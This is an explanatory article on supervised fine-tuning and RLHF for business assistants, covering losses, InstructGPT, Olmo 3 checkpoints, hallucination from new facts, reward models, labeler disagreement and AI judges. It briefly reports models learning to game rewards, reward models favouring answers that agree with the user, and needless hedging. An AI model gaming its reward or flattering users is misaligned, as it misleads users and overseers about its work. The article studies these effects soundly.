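# Supervised Fine-Tuning Followed by RLHF for Business Assistants: Gains and Side Effects

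## Base models, business assistants and the two training stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two training stages that turn a language model into an assistant. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues. With only this training, the model is unreliable for office work, so developers train it further, first on example answers to requests (SFT) and then on judgements about which of several answers is better (RLHF). Nearly all the assistants that companies use to draft letters, summarise reports and answer questions have had some version of this training.

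### What a base model does with a request

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and then choosing the next. During pre-training, the long first phase, the model works through its collection of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to give more probability to the token that really came next. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the quantity that pre-training makes as small as possible as

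−Σₜ log π(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a training text, and π is the probability that the model assigns to the next token given all the earlier ones. Nothing in the formula refers to a user, a request or a good answer. A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained.

A base model continues the text it is given rather than answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, notes. Suppose a manager types "Write a reply to this customer, whose order came two weeks late" and pastes in the complaint. An assistant should write the reply, but a base model produces whatever is likely to come next. The manager's line could come from a training handout for call-centre staff, so the model may write a second exercise, about a customer who received the wrong size. The complaint could come from a review site, so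 the model may write more complaints. It may also write a polite letter, since some web pages contain sample letters. All of these are reasonable predictions, but only the letter is useful to the manager.

Users of early base models got round this by writing a request as a document to be continued. They would write out several complaints, each with a courteous reply beneath it, then add the new complaint and let the model continue the pattern. This works well enough to show that the base model already has much of the needed ability. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave school mathematics problems to a base model with 7 billion parameters in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* It got 56 per cent right in a single attempt, but with sixteen attempts per problem, at least one answer was right 94 per cent of the time or more. A fully trained assistant made from the same base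 model reached 93 per cent in a single attempt. On this kind of task, at least, the later training mostly made the model more reliable. School mathematics is a favourable case, though, because the right answer is a number that anyone can recognise.

Chaudhari and colleagues call the gap between predicting text and serving a user an "objective mismatch". Training the model directly on what the user wants is difficult because, as they point out, for many tasks nobody can write the user's aim down as a formula. Their example is humour, and a tactful apology to an angry customer is no easier to define.

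### What a business assistant has to do

The best-documented early data on commercial demand come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. About 46 per cent of the prompts asked for new text, 12 per cent were open questions, 11 per cent asked for brainstorming, 7 per cent for rewriting and 4 per cent for summaries. Just under 3 per cent were questions about a supplied text. The prompts came from a web page for trying out the models, not from customers' finished products, so experiments may be over-represented.

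In the late-order example, the manager may want a reply under 120 words, with the order number in the first line and no bullet points, and the assistant must follow all of these instructions. If the manager attaches the company's refund policy, the assistant must make only promises found in the policy. Ouyang and colleagues call such tasks "closed-domain", meaning that the output should contain no information absent from the input. The tone also has to suit an annoyed paying customer.

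The assistant also has to correct the person it works for. If a manager asks for a letter saying that customers have thirty days to return goods, but the attached policy gives them fourteen, the assistant should point out the discrepancy. This duty conflicts with the others, because a program that only obeyed would write thirty days in the letter. Ouyang and colleagues listed failure to notice false premises among the remaining faults of their trained models.

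### The two stages and their history

In SFT, labelers (people paid to write or judge answers) write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains to reproduce them. In RLHF, labelers compare several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so its answers score higher.

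The two stages rest on different ideas. As Chaudhari and colleagues explain it, SFT copies behaviour that people approve of without saying what makes it good, whereas RLHF tries to recover the aim behind people's approval and then train towards it. The second stage also asks for a different kind of labour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that annotators no longer need to produce a perfect response, since they only compare responses that the model has produced. (The survey uses "two-stage RLHF" for something narrower, namely fitting the reward model and then training against it.)

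In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. In a game, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. For a language model, the position is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the move is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the policy also defines a probability distribution over whole answers to a prompt.

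Christiano and colleagues developed RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, using human preferences in place of a hand-written score. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, training them to continue texts in a given style and to write summaries. Stiennon and colleagues developed the work on summaries further in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues then applied RLHF to the whole range of requests from OpenAI's customers. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers, started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3, and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the reinforcement learning. The labelers clearly preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's, and the model was named InstructGPT. OpenAI used much the same training for ChatGPT, a conversational product it released in November 2022.

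For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT and PPO together took less than 2 per cent as much computation as pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, lists 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pre-training, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for PPO. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) This comparison leaves out the labelers' pay.

### How the recipe has changed

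Developers in 2026 still begin with SFT, but what follows varies a good deal. The most open example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after pre-training. The first is SFT. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known one. This last stage also includes general chat prompts, where no simple check can grade the answer.

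The datasets also differ in scale. InstructGPT's SFT data held about 13,000 prompts and its comparison data 33,000. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers directly without writing out its reasoning first, the counts are about 2.2 million and 260,000. A team of 40 contractors could not write that many answers, so other language models supplied many of them. The Olmo 3 team also built many of the preference pairs without judging the answers, by labelling a large model's answer as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected.

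Verifiable rewards now do much of what reward models once did, partly because developers distrust reward models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training finished with verifiable rewards and no RLHF. Every prompt in the reinforcement learning data allows an automatic check of correctness, so the developers didn't have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon, ordered mainly by how easily the model could game the reward. Mathematics and coding come early and RLHF comes last, which shortens the time the model trains against a score it might learn to exploit.

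None of this helps much with the reply to the customer, because a program can count the words in an apology but cannot tell whether it will placate anyone. Business writing therefore still needs some form of preference judgement. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's developers placed RLHF after the verifiable rewards to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. Six months later, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), they ran the two together for the larger model, sending each answer either to a checker or to a reward model. They then trained several specialist copies, including one trained mainly by RLHF for conversation, and merged the specialists' skills into a single model. During merging, the single model writes an answer, and training raises or lowers the probability of each token according to how likely the relevant specialist would be to write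 it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, also trains specialists and merges them this way.

The term RLHF no longer always means that people gave the feedback directly. In 2022, human labelers compared the answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes a standard method in which the annotators may be people or language models. Chang and colleagues have a stage called RLHF but commissioned no new human annotation. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the RLHF stage uses a large language model that weighs the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. That judge was itself trained on preference data, so any human opinion in the data reaches the assistant indirectly. DeepSeek's engineers also use a model as judge, with a small number of human annotations, but they present this as a replacement for RLHF.

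The term "RLHF" therefore doesn't establish whether people or AI models judged the responses. "Preference tuning" is the safer general term because it covers RLHF, DPO and similar training on comparisons made by either. The source of the comparisons matters for evidence about side effects, since a habit that InstructGPT learned from its labelers' preferences might come from another model's preferences in a 2026 model.

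### Crediting an effect to a stage

The cleanest way to trace flattery or padded answers to a training stage is to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage and give all the copies the same test. The change from the base model to the SFT checkpoint is then due to SFT, and the change from there to the next checkpoint is due to preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used this method to compare InstructGPT with a version of the same model that had gone through SFT only.

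Ettinger and colleagues released the Olmo 3 checkpoints and their scores. These are some results for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat answers, corrected for length) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFBench (following precise constraints) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
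| PopQA (factual questions) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

DPO added 27 points of chat quality, and the final stage lost 10 of them. The first and last columns alone show only the net gain after SFT, about 18 points. The smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model, with 7 billion parameters, also rose with DPO, from 21.8 to 43.3, and then fell less sharply, to 40.9, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

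Finished products from different companies cannot provide this kind of evidence because they differ in their base models, example answers, judges and order of stages, often in ways the companies do not publish. Any of these could produce the difference a user notices. Even a shared base model is not enough. Chang and colleagues built Rufus-Air on the same base model as two other assistants, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, and tested all three under the same conditions. On IFBench, Rufus-Air scored 76.9 and the others scored 33.6 and 29.3. Rufus-Air's training included a stage devoted to following instructions, but the checkpoint from just before that stage had already scored 63.8, so most of the lead came from earlier.

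Checkpoint scores can also mislead. Chang and colleagues mostly tested each checkpoint on the skills its stage was meant to improve. On Multi-challenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation, their model scored 55.8 after the instruction-following stage and 65.8 at the end of training. One or more of the four stages between those measurements added the ten points, but the published scores do not show which. Testing this way makes side effects hard to detect, because they are by definition changes the developers were not trying to make.

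A stage's effect also depends on the training that came before it. The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct started from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT on worked-out reasoning, rather than from the base model. When Ettinger and colleagues tried both starting points on an intermediate model, starting from the reasoning checkpoint raised the average score across ten tests by 3.3 points. The "After SFT" column above therefore reflects two rounds of SFT.

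The effects of the training method are hard to separate from those of the data. Karouzos and colleagues followed 13 checkpoints from one Olmo 3 base model, sampling them all at the same settings. Two of the training lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data, and their answers lose variety at different stages. A loss of variety attributed to SFT may therefore come from the particular example answers used. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to vary the method and the examples independently, starting from the same base model each time.

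## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from example answers

Training a base model to reproduce example answers is simple, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the prompts and what the answers contain.

### Collecting the examples

OpenAI's customers had learned to write documents for GPT-3 to continue, so they seldom sent it plain requests. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their labelers to write prompts as well as answers. Some prompts were tasks the labelers made up. Others were instructions with several sample questions and answers, or requests based on the uses that companies had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it to customers, who then began to send the plain requests the researchers needed.

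In the final SFT data, 11,295 prompts came from labelers and 1,430 from customers. The total overstates the variety, because the researchers often made several training examples from one labeler's instruction by attaching different sample questions to it. The answers were also short, typically about a sentence long. The median length was 18 tokens for answers to labelers' prompts and 39 for answers to customers' prompts.

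The labelers had to work out what each prompt's writer wanted, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. When being helpful to the user conflicted with being truthful or harmless, their instructions for the training data were to put helpfulness first.

### The loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. The SFT loss has the same form as the pre-training loss, but it counts only the tokens of the answer. For a single example, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give it as

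−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer, and π is again the model's probability for each token. The model reads the prompt, but how well it predicts the prompt does not affect the loss.

Suppose the prompt asks for the opening of a letter, and the labeler's answer is "Dear Anna", treated as two tokens. The model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "Anna" a probability of 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the first token contributes 0.69 to the loss and the second 2.30, for a total of 3.00 after rounding. This total equals the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, which is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

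Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Raising the probability of "Anna" from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the total loss by 0.69, as much as raising the probability of "Dear" from 0.5 to 1. Most of the possible reduction therefore comes from tokens to which the model assigned low probability. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of "Anna" lowers the combined probability of the alternatives.

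During SFT, when the model predicts "Anna", the token before it is always the labeler's "Dear", even if the model would have written "Hello". In use, the model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and SFT gives it no practice at that.

### InstructGPT's training run

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 epochs, or passes through the examples. The validation loss, which is the loss on examples kept out of training, rose after the first epoch. This is normally a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model is learning peculiarities of its training examples, and a reason to stop. But further training kept raising both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

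A likely explanation is that validation loss and human ratings measure different things. Validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the labeler's exact words, while people rate the answer the model writes. If a model strongly favours one good way to apologise, its validation loss will be high whenever the labeler apologised differently, even though a customer would have no complaint.

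The researchers chose their final SFT models by reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did, so the SFT baseline had already benefited a little from labelers' comparisons. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also started from a different SFT model, trained for only two epochs with 10 per cent pre-training data mixed in. The gap between InstructGPT and the SFT baseline is therefore good evidence about the two recipes, but not a strict before-and-after measurement of RLHF.

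*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training for many epochs helps when SFT is the only stage, but early checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

### Why public task collections were a poor substitute

Collecting answers from paid writers is slow, and researchers already had large public collections of language tasks. Two of these, T0 and FLAN, pair each task with an instruction in ordinary language. Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each and compared both models with their SFT baseline. Labelers preferred the T0 model's answers to the baseline's in 26.8 per cent of comparisons and the FLAN model's in 29.8 per cent. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the same baseline's in 73.4 per cent.

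The models trained on the public collections did worse despite having roughly 70 times as many examples. More examples would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward score levelled off after about 400,000. Both models improved on plain GPT-3, but only to about the level GPT-3 reached with a well-chosen prompt.

The researchers blame the choice of tasks in public datasets, which favour those a program can mark, such as classifying a review as positive or negative. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent of their requests were for classification or question answering. Practising one-word classifications may not teach a model how to write to an annoyed customer. Public datasets also tend to be less varied than real users' requests.

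The test favored the SFT baseline. The same team of labelers wrote its examples and judged the comparisons, and the test prompts came from the same source as the customer prompts in training. I doubt this explains the whole gap, but it makes the exact percentages hard to apply to another company.

### What an example answer can and cannot show

Models learn the form of an answer well from examples. Every example responds to its prompt, so the model learns to respond to a prompt rather than continue its text. It can learn a polite tone or the layout of a letter in the same way.

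In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can fail because of the form of a model's answers alone. They tried to train a Llama base model on a card puzzle by reinforcement learning without SFT first, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checking program could not extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. Some other base models follow instructions well enough to skip SFT.

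An example cannot show which of two plausible answers is better, because it contains only one. If the labeler opened with an apology and the model would have opened with the new delivery date, training makes the apology more likely. Because careless and careful examples count equally, this happens whether the apology was the better opening or just the first one the labeler thought of.

An example answer also can't show how bad an error is. Suppose the labeler wrote "fourteen days" where the model favoured "thirty", and "regret" where it favoured "apologise". If the model gave "fourteen" and "regret" a probability of 0.1 each, each adds 2.30 to the loss. But the wrong refund period could cost the company money, while the choice between "regret" and "apologise" is a matter of taste. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the training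 target is the likelihood of the reference answer, not success at the task. Comparisons between answers are collected to supply the missing information about which are better or worse.

### Facts the base model does not know

A labeler can look up a fact that the base model never learned and put it in an example answer. Training on that answer pushes the model to state something it has no basis for, and several researchers suspected that this teaches models to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

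They first tested which facts the model could already get right by collecting 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of sample questions as prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. Then they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions did not appear in training, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

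The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy peaked, after five to ten epochs, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 epochs the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen in proportion to their share of the training data. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on facts the base model had reliably known dropped from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data.

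This is in some tension with InstructGPT's results, in which long training improved ratings. The datasets are too different for epoch counts to transfer between them, but a developer who trains for style may well train past the point that is best for factual accuracy.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training set treated this way, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent, but it answered only 58.7 per cent of questions. Multiplying the two figures gives about 36 per cent of all questions answered correctly, down from 43, so the model also stopped answering some questions it could have got right. This may be a good trade for a customer-service assistant, but probably not for brainstorming.

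In a follow-up on newer models, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop. The researchers reduced the drop to about 2 points by saving a copy of the model after one epoch and penalising the model when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

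Kaplan and colleagues also questioned the idea that the model picks up a habit of guessing. They taught it which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Learning a million new facts cut accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, and by at most 4 when they were codes. The model knew none of the invented places, so a habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. I find this persuasive for places and countries, but the experiment covered no other kind of fact, and it does not directly explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage spread to unrelated kinds of question.

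The effect is smaller with ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's.

In the most effective method from *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the example answers to keep only claims that the base model could recall consistently. Two small models trained this way invented fewer facts, including when writing biographies, and largely kept their general abilities.

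A business that wants its assistant to quote a refund policy therefore has good reason to put the policy in the prompt, both in the training examples and when the assistant is in use. The model can then learn to quote a policy from the prompt without having to memorise one.

### Memorising or generalising

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how far SFT generalizes beyond its examples. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) trained a competitive assistant on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it a style of answering. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that they copied its style much better than its factual accuracy.

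Gekhman and colleagues agree that most knowledge comes from pre-training, but they argue that SFT teaches more than style. A model fine-tuned on facts the base model sometimes got right reached 43.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.5 per cent for one fine-tuned on facts the base model always got right. Both sets of examples had the same format, so the choice of facts must have affected how well the model used its existing knowledge.

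Chu and colleagues made the best-known case against SFT. In their card puzzle, the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the new values. From the same checkpoint and with equal computation, more SFT cut success under the new rule from 11.5 to 3.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0. In a navigation task, the researchers replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". The share of correct steps fell from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent with SFT and rose to 91.8 with reinforcement learning.

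Lin and colleagues replied in October 2025 that the prompts were at fault, because a model can ignore rules that never change during training. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. After ordinary SFT, they gave the model new names for the four moves, and it failed every time. But when they scored its replies by the old names without telling it, it succeeded almost as often as before. The model could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new names.

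They then varied the names during training and, separately, added worked reasoning to the example answers. These are the success rates for their Qwen model, in per cent.

| Training | Original commands | Commands renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
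| SFT with both | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied prompts fixed the renaming problem but did not help with harder puzzles, which also required worked reasoning in the training examples. The result refutes the claim that SFT can only memorise. It is weaker evidence that SFT matches reinforcement learning, because the reasoning examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The comparison was also uneven, because a Llama model solved only 43 per cent of its training puzzles after reinforcement learning, against 99 per cent after the best SFT.

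Later experiments point to other conditions that earlier comparisons overlooked. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one epoch, the models showed the familiar pattern of better mathematics and little or no gain elsewhere. Over eight epochs, performance on several other subjects dipped and then rose above the base model's. Poor solutions in the training data hurt performance broadly, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Training on the long solutions also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests.

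Hou and colleagues compared the amount of data each method received. In their setting, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT usually used one correct solution. When they gave SFT as many attempts, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers, it generalised about as well. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90 per cent of the examples came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced and 10 per cent from a larger model. SFT is evidently good at passing on what another model has learned, but someone still has to train that other model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, starts from the older view that reinforcement learning generalises better and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data.

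Most of this dispute concerns puzzles and mathematics, with rewards from automatic checks rather than human preferences, so it provides little direct evidence on whether SFT or RLHF is better for an assistant that writes letters. The nearest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who compared training on mathematics examples that included long reasoning with training on only the short final solutions. On a test of following instructions, their largest Qwen model scored 71.7 per cent after training on the short solutions and 68.9 after training on the long ones, up from 64.2 for the base model. The short solutions also led to better open-ended answers, as scored by a reward model, and both results held for the two other base models they compared. The long reasoning did help with harder problems.

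## Human comparisons and the reward model

RLHF begins with labelers' comparisons, from which the reward model learns to score answers.

### From rankings to scores

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed a labeler one prompt with four to nine answers, most of them written by SFT models. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7, flagged faults such as invented information, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and one of nine contains 36. The researchers dropped tied pairs and trained the reward model on the rest.

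The method assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a single score, r(x, y). It also assumes that a labeler's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores, d = r(x, A) − r(x, B):

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. The difference d is the log-odds, or natural logarithm of the odds, that the labeler prefers A. If d is 0, the labeler is equally likely to prefer either answer. If d is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73 per cent chance that the labeler prefers A.

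The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. When the labeler chose A, this is

−log [1 / (1 + e^(−d))]

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a letter that opens with an apology and 0.5 to one that opens with the new delivery date. If the labeler also preferred the apology, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler preferred the delivery date, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training then raises the score of the chosen letter and lowers the other, and it pushes harder when the model had expected the opposite choice.

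Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

The reward model is itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. Customers wrote 80 per cent of the about 33,000 prompts in the comparison data, so the comparison data reflected real demand much more closely than the SFT data did.

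Each answer in a ranking appears in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single epoch. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once, and they still stopped after one epoch.

Comparisons show the seriousness of an error only indirectly. The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with what the mistake would cost the company. If every labeler prefers "apologise" to "regret", the gap becomes just as large as it does when every labeler rejects a letter with the wrong refund period.

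### What disagreement does to the score

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, even though OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings. A separate group of labelers, hired without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. Researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so carelessness among contractors is probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

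Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of choices by those left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labelers shared.

Disagreement between labelers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices, so an accuracy of 72.4 per cent is not necessarily poor. Suppose each pair has a more popular answer, and labelers differ only by chance. If all pairs were equally difficult, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean that each labeler picked the popular answer about 84 per cent of the time. If some pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, the figure would be about 73 per cent. Even a model that always predicted the popular answer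 would therefore match an individual labeler only 73 to 84 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's reward model could have been almost as good as its data allowed, or well short of that.

Random mistakes by labelers mainly shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. If labelers split 73 to 27 over similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the gap is 1, and with enough comparisons the better answer still scores higher. A shared bias doesn't average out. If labelers tend to favour answers that agree with the user, or long and neatly formatted ones, more comparisons teach the reward model that tendency more precisely. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged by only one labeler because of cost, which also made it hard to tell mistakes from real differences in taste.

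A company with a fixed budget must choose between covering more requests and collecting more answers to each. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice on about 11,000 mathematics questions, varying the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. It measured how well the reward model picked the best of several new solutions. For the same amount of data, adding questions improved the reward model's picks more than adding solutions per question. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment involved no human disagreement, and the result may not fully apply to letters and summaries.

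The same researchers also trained assistants against reward models of different sizes. The 32-billion-parameter reward model gave better results on reasoning tasks, but the 9-billion-parameter one did better on a test of general chat quality. The researchers suggest that the larger model had fitted the noise in people's preferences, but did not test this explanation directly.

### Whose preferences the model learns

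Labelers, rather than the users who had asked for them, judged InstructGPT's answers. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three quarters were under 35. Labelers saw the prompt but not the situation behind it, so a labeler reading the late-order complaint would not know whether the customer was about to cancel a large contract.

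OpenAI's researchers also shaped the result by writing the labeling instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model had learned somewhat different priorities from those used to judge the finished assistant.

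Labelers generally skipped comparisons that needed specialist knowledge they lacked. This avoids bad judgements but gives the reward model fewer comparisons to learn from in specialist fields. A labeler who does judge a tax memo without knowing tax law can assess its clarity much more easily than its accuracy.

The reward model then combines everyone's choices into one score. If 60 per cent of labelers prefer a formal apology and 40 per cent prefer a warm one, the formal letter scores higher for every customer, unless the prompt indicates which is wanted. Conflicting preferences can also teach the model to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models trained on data that people and AI curated together, reports this effect in early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

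### Experts and crowdworkers

Hiring experts is the obvious remedy for labelers who cannot check an answer. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much difference this makes, using a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The main comparison used the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on about half the pairs.

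The choice of group did not change the ranking of the six models in the dataset, because the disagreements largely cancelled out. A reward model trains on individual comparisons, so Jha expects the disagreements to affect it more, but did not train one to test this. The prompts were also general requests, and the gap could well be larger on professional documents, where crowdworkers may miss substantive errors.

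Experts disagree about professional documents too. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) had three annotators with PhDs independently rank research reports. Their agreement was 63 per cent at first and about 85 per cent after discussion. Experts seem to agree more on narrower questions, such as whether a report mentions a particular risk, than on which of several reports is best. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had ten annotators at PhD level judge whether a report contained a specified piece of knowledge fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is not directly comparable with the percentages from *DeepResearch RewardBench*.

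Expert time is expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, offered specialists $250 an hour. *Thomson* (2026), which describes models trained for specialist fields, recommends checking the labeling guidelines for gaps before any expert sees them. It uses the experts' labels mainly to set up and check AI judges, which then do most of the grading.

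### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade an answer or choose between two. It can produce far more comparisons than a team of people. The usual check is how often it agrees with human labels, and that rate depends on who supplied the labels. All three judges Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

The judges were also unstable. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, they reversed their preference on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. In another test, one judge matched its earlier verdict only 47 per cent of the time when nothing but the output format changed. Developers can cancel some of the order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

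*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes reward models trained on preference pairs built from an AI judge's labels. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs with other judges' labels, 91.7 per cent kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2 per cent reversed, so the training data depended little on the choice of judge. But the judges' agreement doesn't establish that lawyers would have chosen the same answers, because language models can share blind spots.

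### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, usually with a weight for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. In the simplest version, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

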